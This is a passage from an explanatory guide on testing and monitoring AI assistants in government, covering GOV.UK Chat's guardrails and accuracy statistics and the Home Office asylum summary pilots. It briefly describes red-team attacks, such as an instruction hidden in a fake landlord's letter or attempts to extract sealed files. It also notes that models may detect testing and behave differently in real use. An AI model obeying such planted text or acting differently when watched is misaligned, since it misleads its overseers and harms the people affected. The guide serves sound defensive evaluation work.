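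The routine questions should be a random sample of what officers ask. The office can take them from old emails to supervisors before launch and from the log afterwards.

A random sample contains few rare cases. If one question in a hundred depends on an exception such as paragraph 15, a set of 400 will include about four such questions, and the assistant could get all four wrong and still score 99%. The office therefore needs a separate set, with its own pass mark, of perhaps 60 questions in which an exception changes the answer.

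Most of the out-of-scope test requests should fall just outside the model's scope, such as asking whether a particular tenant deserves support. Requests on remote topics, like those in *OffTopicEval*, are easier to write but are a poor test of how the model handles the requests officers are likely to make.

To test how the system handles hostile requests, the office needs someone who will try hard to get past its constraints. A colleague might put an instruction to the model in a fake landlord's letter, or try to get the contents of a sealed file. The share of attacks that succeed depends mostly on the attacker's skill, so the office should repair the fault behind every successful attack and add the attack to the permanent test set.

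Some tests should also come at the end of a long conversation, because tests that start a new conversation for every question would miss any errors that earlier messages cause. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the official guidance for users of the British government's assistant, advises them to clear old messages before starting a new topic because this makes answers more accurate.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

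The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, has published much more about its testing than most public bodies. It built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but that the answers fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK and a few contained hallucinations.

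DSIT, the government department that includes GDS, published an official record of the version that went into a pilot in October 2025. The corpus held about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, because GDS had removed types of document likely to contain personal data or unsuitable for a chatbot. Software split the pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the corpus leaves out the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority.

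Before the model writes an answer, ordinary code rejects any question containing what looks like an email address, phone number or card number. A guardrail checks for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. A router sorts questions into types, such as greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. For the last type, the software searches by meaning and then re-ranks the results, giving more weight to some kinds of document. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes an answer from the retrieved passages and links to the pages.

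A second guardrail then checks the answer for things like personal data and political rhetoric. Both guardrails are further calls to a language model, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, so they can make mistakes too. They also affect speed, and an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Users liked a version that displayed the first words while the model was still writing, but GDS would have to redesign some of the guardrails to offer this.

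### How GDS tests it

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out six criteria:

- groundedness in the retrieved GOV.UK content;
- relevance and answer rate, including the correct handling of out-of-scope questions;
- factual accuracy, checked against GOV.UK;
- factual completeness;
- reliability, which means consistent answers and performance;
- reputational safety, which means a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

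Each change to the assistant was meant to improve at least one of these measures without worsening the others. The housing office's wrong advice about the tenant with a daughter would pass on groundedness but fail on completeness, which is a good reason to score the two separately. Accuracy here means agreement with GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats a mistake on a GOV.UK page would still count as accurate.

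GDS uses three forms of evaluation. Automated tests compare the assistant's answers with ideal answers written by staff. In manual evaluation, subject experts read real conversations, and specialists from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute attack the system. Automated monitoring flags possible problems in live use for a person to examine.

The automated tests also cover each component separately, according to the documentation for the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation*. The router, for instance, is tested on its own set of questions, each labelled with the correct category. The housing office could do the same without much work. If its overall score fell from 94% to 88%, separate tests of the search and the topic guardrail would save days of guessing about the cause.

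### What does 90% accuracy mean?

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy was 76% in the earliest benchmark and 90% in the most recent figures, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that one answer in ten contains a false statement. But an answer that leaves out an exception can harm a tenant as much as a false one.

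Any score from a sample depends partly on which questions happened to be in it. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen answers is accurate, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 90% accuracy on 1,000 answers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. GDS would need four times as many answers to halve the margin.

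GDS ran two pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and assessors scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people used the assistant in the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. GDS doesn't say which sample the 90% figure comes from, but the margin of error would be 1.8 percentage points for the first and 1.6 for the second.

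With samples of this size, a rise from 76% to 90% is far too large to be due to chance. But GDS doesn't say whether the earliest benchmark used similar questions or equally strict assessors, and it credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better underlying models. So we can't tell from the two figures how much its changes to retrieval or instructions helped.

The formula assumes that each question is a separate random draw. In the app pilot, people asked about four questions each on average, presumably often on the same subject, so the 1,338 answers contain less information than if each had gone to a different person. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes by the assessors. For both reasons, the 1.6 points is a minimum.

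The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79) and 9% got an inaccurate one. The other 12% got no answer. An institution should publish both its answer rate and its accuracy rate, because it can easily raise one at the expense of the other. An assistant that refuses every hard question will look very accurate. GOV.UK Chat sometimes gives a partial answer when GOV.UK has no complete one, which raises the answer rate but may lower the accuracy score.

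User ratings are much less certain. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot, and 33 and 29 out of 45 round to these percentages. If the percentages come from those responses, the margin of error on the 73% is 13 points, before allowing for the 596 users who didn't respond.

### What can 508 failed attacks prove?

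According to the Government Digital Service, none of the 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during the two pilots succeeded. The margin formula does not work here, because with no successes it gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant were perfectly safe.

A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making 508 failures in a row surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible *p* is the one for which this chance is 5%:

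(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. For 508 attempts, 3/508 is about 0.6%, or one attack in 170.

The 0.6% upper limit is unsound because the attacks were not like random draws from all future attacks. One person may try twenty versions of the same trick, and if the first fails, the others will probably fail for the same reason. If the 508 attempts used only 30 distinct methods, for example, the rule would give an upper limit of 10% for an untried method, and even this assumes that future attackers choose methods in the same way.

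An attacker who finds a wording that works can also repeat it and post it online, so the success rate of attacks could rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a day. The people in the pilots may have been mostly curious, and someone who expects to gain money or publicity would try harder.

GDS doesn't explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted only the requests its guardrail flagged, the total would leave out any attack the guardrail missed, and a perfect record would be almost guaranteed. Somebody would have to read a random sample of the other 26,000 questions and answers to check for missed attacks.

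In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lloyd (2026) cited the assistant's clean record in the October 2025 pilot as evidence of its safety. The expert attacks are better evidence, because the attackers knew how to test the system. The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that internal testers had got an earlier version to misbehave that year. Later tests by the AI Security Institute and others found the system resilient overall, but the testers pointed out that nobody can guarantee that every attack will fail, according to DSIT. The institute is part of the same department as GDS, so its tests were not fully independent either.

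### Results since the launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the assistant available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no new accuracy figure, and GDS appears to have published none since.

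If all 15,000 questions were in scope and the pilot's rates held, about 1,300 got an inaccurate answer. That number could grow quickly. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users. Trendall also reported that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the department thinks the assistant could handle up to half of them.

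The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns on tax for people with little money, tested the assistant in May with common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. But it said that someone who gave a house to a sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

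Another answer began by saying that a person with a £33,000 pension did not need to repay a winter fuel payment. The charge depends on total income, and other income could have taken this person over the £35,000 threshold. The answer then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed this. The wording of that line matters because DSIT's official record names the user as the person who verifies each answer.

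LITRG found accuracy below 90% but gave no figure, and noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The two results are compatible. If a tenth of all questions concern tax, the assistant could answer 72% of those and 92% of the rest accurately and still score 90% overall. GDS could show whether accuracy is lower on tax by publishing a score for each subject, although a sample of 100 tax questions would give a margin of error of about six points.

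Small outside tests are good for finding faults but poor for estimating error rates. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions and found some of its answers wrong. Even if all 37 answers had been correct, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of 8%.

An average also treats all errors alike. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 artificial questions and compared their answers with GOV.UK's information. The models were generally accurate but varied a lot, and a few answers were badly wrong. One model generated the false claim that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order. The housing office should therefore mark each wrong answer as minor or serious, and set a separate limit for serious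 ones.

### Choosing the housing office's pass marks

A pass mark has to be higher than the accuracy it is meant to demonstrate. If the housing assistant's true accuracy were 90%, it would pass about half the time with a pass mark of 360 out of the 400 routine questions, but less than 3% of the time with a pass mark of 372.

With the higher mark, an assistant with a true accuracy of 93% would fail the test nearly half the time, even though it meets the claim. One with 95% would pass about 97% of the time. The office can reduce such unfair failures by using more questions, but it shouldn't just repeat the test until the assistant passes, because a bad assistant will also pass eventually.

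The rule of three gives the number of cases for the logging test. If a supervisor picks 60 past cases at random and can reconstruct them all, the share of all cases with incomplete records is probably below 3/60, or 5%. The rule works much better here than for attacks, because nobody chooses the cases to defeat the log. It could still mislead if one software fault had damaged every record from a particular week.

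The supervisor should pick the cases from the payments system, because a sample of log entries would miss any case that the software never logged. She should have had no part in the cases, and she shouldn't ask the officers to fill in gaps from memory. For each case, she has to recover every field of the record and the text of the system prompt that the record cites.

Some decisions will have no log entry because the officer didn't use the assistant. To check whether entries are also being lost, a tester can send 60 requests at noted times over several weeks and confirm that every one appears in the log. The tester can also change an entry in a copy of the log and see whether the hash check detects the change.

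### Letting a model mark the answers

If an officer needs five minutes to mark an answer, 400 answers take 33 hours, and the office has to repeat the work after every change. Many institutions therefore have a second language model do the marking. The grader receives the question, the answer, instructions on what to look for and usually a reference answer.

GDS's graders measure factual precision and recall, among other things. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's points that the answer includes. Suppose the reference answer on hospital stays has three points: the office can backdate, the limit is three months, and neither applies if somebody else had authority to claim. If the assistant's answer gives only the first two, its precision is 100% (2/2), but its recall is 67% (2/3) because it omits the exception.

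The same measures can test the search on its own. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes using a model to compare the retrieved passages with the reference answer. If paragraph 15 is missing from the passages, the office knows the search was at fault.

The errors a grader can detect depend on the material it receives. *The judge*, documentation from the chatbot software company Rasa, warns that its relevance score is calculated without the reference text, so a wrong answer can score highly if it addresses the question. A groundedness score catches invented facts but not an accurate answer to a different question, so the office needs both scores.

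A grader should also give the same verdict each time, but consistency isn't enough. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four graders repeatedly check the output of two simulated personnel tools, one that drafted performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. The graders answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text stayed within its word limit, and gave a reason for each answer. Shergadwala grouped the reasons by content and measured how often the most common reason came up.

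The graders' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but their reasons often differed. For checks that required counting words, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of runs because the graders reported different counts. It appeared in 35% to 83% of runs for checks of tone and style, and in more than 90% when the grader only had to find specific items in the text.

A wrong count sometimes does no harm. If the limit is 200 words, a grader that counts 150 in one run and 160 in the next will correctly pass the text both times. But its verdict would be unreliable near the limit, and its consistency on other texts wouldn't reveal the problem. The study measured only consistency, so the 99% doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything it can check. The housing office should do this for paragraph numbers, dates and the edition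 of the rulebook, and use a model only to compare meanings.

To find out whether the grader's verdicts are right, the office has to compare them with people's. Two officers could mark the same 200 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's, and settle any disagreements with the rulebook. Overall agreement is a misleading measure because, if 90% of answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the officers 90% of the time and never catch an error. The office should count separately how many right answers and how many wrong answers the grader passes. Since 200 random answers may include only 20 wrong ones, the office should add some answers with known errors.

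It can then correct the grader's score. Suppose the grader passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and gives the assistant a score of 90%. If *a* is the true accuracy, then

0.98*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*) = 0.90

which gives *a* = 0.50 / 0.58, or 86%. The assistant would look as if it met the office's claim when it didn't. GDS has experts and automated tools assess its answers, but its account of the pilots doesn't report how often the two agree.

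The grader may also miss the kinds of errors the assistant makes, particularly if both use the same model. GDS's testing software can use Amazon's Nova models to grade an assistant that runs on Claude, which probably reduces this risk. The office should keep whichever grader it uses on a fixed version, because a supplier's update to the grader can change the score even when the assistant stays the same.

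### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and corpus that was tested. When any of them changes, the office should rerun the whole test set (a regression test), because adding a sentence about hospital stays to the system prompt can affect answers about late rent.

Test results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. The documentation for the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat* mentions a frozen copy of the search index for testing. If the index stays the same, a difference in the score must come from the model, the instructions or chance. The team still has to test the live index afterwards, because that is what the public uses.

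The corpus is the hardest part to keep up with. GOV.UK's pages change every day, and the software updates the index each time. The housing office's rulebook changes perhaps twice a year, so its staff can update the reference answers when it does. If they forget, the test will count last year's limit as correct and the current one as wrong.

Comparing only the total scores in a regression test discards much of the information. Suppose the old version got 376 of the 400 questions right and the new one gets 372. The drop of four could come from 14 questions that are newly wrong and 10 that are newly right. Chance alone often produces a difference of this size between two runs, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The office can check this by running the old version twice and counting how many answers change. Somebody should still read the 14 newly wrong answers.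 If they are scattered over the whole rulebook, they may well be noise, but if 12 of them concern backdating, the new version has a fault that is hard to see from the total.

A fixed test set also becomes a slightly worse guide to other questions each time staff adjust the prompt until a failed question passes. GDS prohibits fixes aimed at particular queries and requires every improvement to work across all its guidance. The office could also withhold 100 questions from the people who write the prompt and use them only before a launch.

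### Watching live use

Even a good test before launch may not predict what happens afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. It describes good practice as still immature, and leaves open how often to monitor, who should do it and how much to automate.

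Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in real use. Test requests should therefore go through the same screen as real ones, in officers' own words, with nothing to mark them as tests.

The best protection is to have an officer check real answers against the rulebook. Each week the housing office could draw 50 at random from the log. Suppose 5% of answers are normally wrong. The officer would then expect to find about 10 errors in the 200 answers checked over four weeks. If the office investigates whenever there are 17 or more, it will have a false alarm in about one four-week period in 40. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the office will have about a four in five chance of detecting the change within four weeks.

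Four weeks is a long time if the errors are serious, so the office should also read every answer that officers complain about or that software flags. It must keep these answers separate from the random sample because they contain far more errors than usual. A rise in their number may only mean that officers have become better at reporting errors.

Some events should stop the assistant without any statistics. The housing office could suspend it at once if:

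- an officer sees text from a file she has no right to open;
- a payment changes without an officer's entry;
- the software stops writing to the log;
- the supplier changes the model before the office has rerun its tests.

A named manager on duty should have the power to switch the assistant off without asking whoever bought it. Officers must also be able to work without it, so the office should practise for a day with only the rulebook and the case files. Before switching the assistant back on, the office should run the full test plan and recheck the cases that officers decided since the last satisfactory sample, starting with the refusals.

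## How can an institution measure the model's influence on decisions?

Checking answers against the rulebook shows how often the housing assistant is wrong, but not how often a wrong answer changes an officer's decision or whether officers decide better with the assistant. To find that out, the housing office has to study its officers' decisions as well as the assistant's output. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, tried to do this in 2024 with two tools for asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send somebody back to persecution.

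### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who had one of two AI tools with colleagues who had neither. Officials decide asylum claims using the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the ministry's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcript. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the country notes in reply to an official's question.

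| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Officials with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Logged cases with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Interviews with users afterwards | 11 | 10 |

Officials logged their own times. The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when officials wrote the decision.

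Assessors compared quality by reviewing a sample of decisions from each group and recording the results in Calibre, the ministry's quality-check system. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and traced none of the faults to the summaries. The researchers also asked users about over-reliance, and nobody they interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse, and recommended a full evaluation after any wider launch.

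In a user survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. To keep the pilot simple, the designers did not have the summaries show where in the transcript each fact came from.

### What the pilots could not establish

Technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it meant that officials used only summaries without known errors. The results therefore can't show how often an official would have noticed that a summary left out, say, an arrest.

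The 23-minute saving also includes only the officials' time. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to check each summary against its transcript, the ministry as a whole saves very little.

The finding of similar quality is weak too. The Home Office doesn't say how many decisions it sampled. Even if assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot and upheld about half, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points, so they could easily have missed the effect of a tool that spoiled one decision in 20.

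The assessors may not have been consistent either. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covers June to December 2025 and reports that senior caseworkers found only 38% of the decision assessments they checked satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The figure was even lower the year before, when the summary pilot took place. Unreliable assessment makes real differences in decision quality look smaller. Suppose assessors reject 60% of bad decisions and 20% of good ones. If the share of bad decisions rose from 10% to 15%, the rejection rate would rise only from 24% to 26%.

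The Home Office chose the pilot units because they were available, and it doesn't mention assigning officials to the groups at random. If quicker or more experienced officials got the summaries, that would explain some of the 23 minutes. Each group in the summary comparison had only 15 officials, so two or three slow readers could have noticeably changed the result. The policy search comparison is somewhat more reliable, because the groups were closer in size and had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

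Interviews are a poor way to detect over-reliance, since an official who never learns that a summary left out a fact can't report that it misled her. An official can also complete every stage of the process and still reach the result that the summary suggested. According to the evaluation, the summaries had no potential to influence decisions because they replaced no stage of the process, but that reason only shows that officials kept formal authority.

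Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. The Home Office refused a request for further information about the evaluation. In June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal under exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence.

### From pilot to everyday use

The Home Office gave all its asylum decision-makers the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. A month before the second launch, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. According to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, the opinion came from lawyers at two barristers' chambers, who called the use of the tools "likely to be unlawful".

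The pilots' quality check compared how many decisions assessors upheld, though the lawyers' opinion treated it as a comparison of outcomes alone. The lawyers wanted the ministry to count how many of the relevant facts each tool had picked up or left out, which is still a better measure. They also doubted that the summaries could save time if officials still read everything, and suspected that officials would rely on the summaries instead.

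Answering for the government on 28 April 2026, the minister told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). A week earlier, Norris had said that an evaluation team in the Cabinet Office had agreed the pilots' methods. That gives some reassurance about the work, but no review of methods can show what officials would have done with the summaries that specialists removed.

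Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction in the government's position, arguing that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This doesn't quite follow, because officials with summaries could still have read the whole transcript. Fifty pages of 250 words each take 50 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and these officials spent about 49 minutes. They could have read a transcript of that length once, while colleagues without summaries reread parts of it. They could also have skimmed, and an average time can't distinguish these possibilities. A record of which pages each official opened would at least show the clearest cases of skipping.

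An official could meet a duty to read everything by reading the summary and then the whole transcript, without comparing them. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the tools' output against the sources. Norris had confirmed in April that policy search had no standard operating procedure, although officials received training on it.

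Specialists screened every summary in the pilot, but apparently not after the launch. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that this was 0.3% of all those produced, based on a total of 70,000. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the actual total, and Illingworth explains that the estimate comes from multiplying an average monthly caseload by four. It is probably too high, since only about 62,000 cases were awaiting an initial decision in September 2025. But even if the true total were 7,000, specialists would have checked only about 3%, so most summaries now reach officials without this check.

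Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 are unaccounted for. Specialists then gave 56 a second review and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Both rates are above the pilot's 9%, but the criteria have changed. A summary now fails if specialists find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low score on that. The 45 failures may include summaries that would have been kept in the pilot and leave out others that would have been removed.

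Officials can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries. So officials either overlooked most of the faulty summaries or didn't report them, and a count of voluntary reports can't show which. Even less information is coming in about policy search because specialist testing has stopped, as a new minister confirmed in August.

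Overall caseload figures are of little use for measuring the model's influence. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. This weakens claims of higher efficiency, but the ministry also had a smaller backlog and a high turnover of staff, so the fall can't be attributed to the tools.

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the Chief Inspector is considering an investigation and that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. If the updated evaluations use the same design as the pilots, they still won't show what officials do when a summary is wrong.

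### A test that shows some reviewers a wrong answer

The housing office could measure this influence with a randomised-output test. It would use closed cases for which two experienced officers, working from the original files, had agreed on the right result. For each case it would prepare a correct summary and a wrong one. Software would then randomly give each officer the file with the correct summary, the wrong one or none. Each officer would see a case only once, but different officers would see it in each of the three forms. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error comes from the summaries.

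The office needs four numbers:

- *e*, the share of the assistant's summaries that are wrong in ordinary use;
- *W*, the share of cases that officers decide wrongly after a wrong summary;
- *C*, the share they decide wrongly after a correct summary;
- *B*, the share they decide wrongly with no summary.

With the assistant, a share *e* of cases comes with a wrong summary and the rest with a correct one, so the total error rate is

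*eW* + (1 − *e*)*C*

The assistant makes decisions more accurate if this is lower than *B*.

Suppose the assistant's summary is wrong in 9% of cases (*e*). Officers make the wrong decision in 40% of those cases (*W*), in 6% of cases with a correct summary (*C*), and in 10% of cases when they work without the assistant (*B*). Out of 1,000 cases, 90 have a wrong summary, and officers get 36 of those wrong. The other 910 have a correct summary, and officers get about 55 of those wrong. That makes about 91 errors, or 9.1%, compared with 100 without the assistant, so the assistant helps slightly. But about 40% of the errors come from the 9% of cases in which its summary was wrong.

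The gain disappears if the assistant gets a little worse. The total equals *B* when

*e* = (*B* − *C*) / (*W* − *C*) = 4 / 34 ≈ 11.8%

With the other numbers unchanged, an assistant that was wrong in 15% of cases would give a total error rate of 11.1%, and one that was wrong in 22% of cases would give 13.5%. The 15% and 22% figures are the two failure rates from the asylum sample, but the results are not estimates for asylum decisions, because the values of *W*, *C* and *B* are invented and a summary can fail a specialist's check without changing anybody's decision. Still, the results show why an institution can't assume that a successful pilot still applies after the assistant's error rate has risen.

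The formula also shows how prior screening makes a tool look better than it is. If specialists removed every wrong summary before the test, the housing office would measure only *C*. It would report a fall in errors from 10% to 6%, but without the screening errors would fall only to 9.1%.

The wrong summaries should contain errors that the assistant has actually made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Specialists at the Home Office had already removed summaries with such errors, about 33 of them if the 334 logged cases were the 91% that passed screening. The Home Office could have shown those summaries, with copies of the transcripts, to officials who weren't handling the claims.

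A model's real errors may occur mostly in long or badly scanned files, which officers also find difficult. The office should therefore give the same difficult files to the group without summaries and calculate that group's error rate on them separately. If officers got 25% of these files wrong without a summary and 40% with a wrong one, the wrong summary would account for only 15 of the 40 percentage points.

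The group without summaries must also work without any other model. In the Chief Inspector's survey of July 2025, 38 of 252 asylum decision-makers (15%) said they had used AI tools other than the ministry's two in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence of inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT. If some officers in the comparison group pasted the file into a chatbot, *B* would measure another model's influence.

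### Accuracy and authority are separate findings

In the example, the assistant reduced errors from 10% to 9.1%. That is a reason to use it, but not evidence that the officers still make the decisions. The table compares three invented offices. All three use the same assistant, which is wrong in 9% of cases, and their officers would get 10% of cases wrong on their own.

| Office | *W* | *C* | Total error rate | *W* − *C* |
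|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers ignore the summary | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 0 points |
| Officers rely on it in part | 40% | 6% | 9.1% | 34 points |
| Officers always follow it | 100% | 0% | 9.0% | 100 points |

The last two offices are almost equally accurate, even though the officers in one of them only add a signature. This difference shows up in *W* − *C* but not in the total error rate.

Suppose a case has only two possible results, such as backdating or refusal, and the wrong summary points to the wrong one. An officer who would decide the same way after either summary adds equally to *W* and *C*, and so does not affect the difference between them. The difference is therefore the share of cases in which officers would follow whichever summary they were given, minus the share in which they would do the opposite. A difference of 34 points means that the summary determines the result in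 at least 34% of the cases tested. The difference directly measures effective authority, on which several of the legal tests of human involvement partly depend.

Influence is also much easier to measure than a small gain in accuracy. If 30 officers each review 12 cases, four of each kind, the office gets 120 reviews in each group. The margin of error on the 34 points is then about 10 points, so the office can be confident that the summaries have a large influence. The margin on the difference between 9.1% and 10% is about seven points, which is too wide for that comparison to be useful. The office would need about 6,000 reviews in each group to shrink the margin to the size of the difference. These figures are slightly optimistic because each officer's reviews tend to resemble one another.

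### What an override rate hides

Counting how often officers reject the assistant's output would be simpler, but this rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. An override rate of 11% is therefore not proof that officers think for themselves, though a manager might reasonably read it that way. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 90 are wrong, and every case has two possible results.

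| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 54 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 55 of 910 | 100 of 910 |
| Override rate | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Wrong decisions | 91 | 181 |

Office A has the error rates from the earlier example. Office B overrides the model just as often but makes twice as many mistakes, because its officers reject recommendations almost regardless of whether they are right.

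A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 11% to 4% over a year, the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Setting a target makes the rate even less informative, since officers can reach a minimum of 10% by rejecting recommendations at random. The rate also misses the influence of summaries, which give officials no recommendation to override. If an official refuses an asylum claim because the summary left out an arrest, the override rate won't reflect the problem.

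For recommendations, an institution can learn more from a silent run. The software produces a recommendation in every case but hides it in a random share of them, and the office compares how often officers' decisions match the shown and hidden recommendations. If they match 92% of those shown and 80% of those hidden, seeing a recommendation raises agreement by 12 percentage points. The office can do this with live cases without putting any applicant at risk from a planted error. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra agreement improved the decisions, and testing that again requires cases with known answers.

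Logs can help an institution choose what to test. The Home Office's policy search tool logs every question, and auditors can examine the log, according to a ministerial answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The Home Office could rerun common questions, find the wrong answers, and use those in a randomised test.

### How reliance changes with use

An officer who checks every line of the assistant's first summaries may check hardly any by the five-hundredth. She may also become better at judging when to trust the assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

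They define each of four effects by comparing groups of people at the same time. Suppose the housing office looks at four groups of officers in the sixth month.

| Officers in month six | Correct decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Have never had the assistant | 90% |
| Receive it for the first time this month | 93% |
| Have had it throughout | 91% |
| Had it for five months and have just lost it | 86% |

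The immediate effect compares first-time users with officers who have never had the assistant, and is a gain of 3 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users and is −2 points. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 1 point for long-term users over officers who have never had the assistant. The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the assistant with those who never had it. It is −4 points, which suggests that officers have forgotten how to do some of the work or have stopped expecting to do it.

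Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four with a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose access at staggered dates. They support the design with mathematics and simulations, not a field trial. The design assumes that each tool gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout, so a supplier's update halfway through would spoil the comparison.

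Their work shows a weakness in the randomised-output test above. If the housing office ran it in month six, when every officer had used the assistant for months, the officers without summaries would get 86% of cases right, not 90%. The assistant would appear to add 5 points, although decisions would be only 1 point better than if the office had never introduced it. Wang and Baiocchi found this bias whenever a trial randomises case by case and people gradually become too trusting, too weary of alerts or better at judging the tool. The office should therefore measure *B* before the launch, or keep a group of officers who don't have the assistant.

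The Home Office's summary pilot ran in two phases of eight weeks, a short time for habits to form. Since April 2026 every caseworker has had the summaries, so there is no comparison group. A baseline will also become harder to establish. The Chief Inspector found that decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months. If this continues, many of the officials working by mid-2027 will never have decided a claim without the tool.

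### Planting errors without harming applicants

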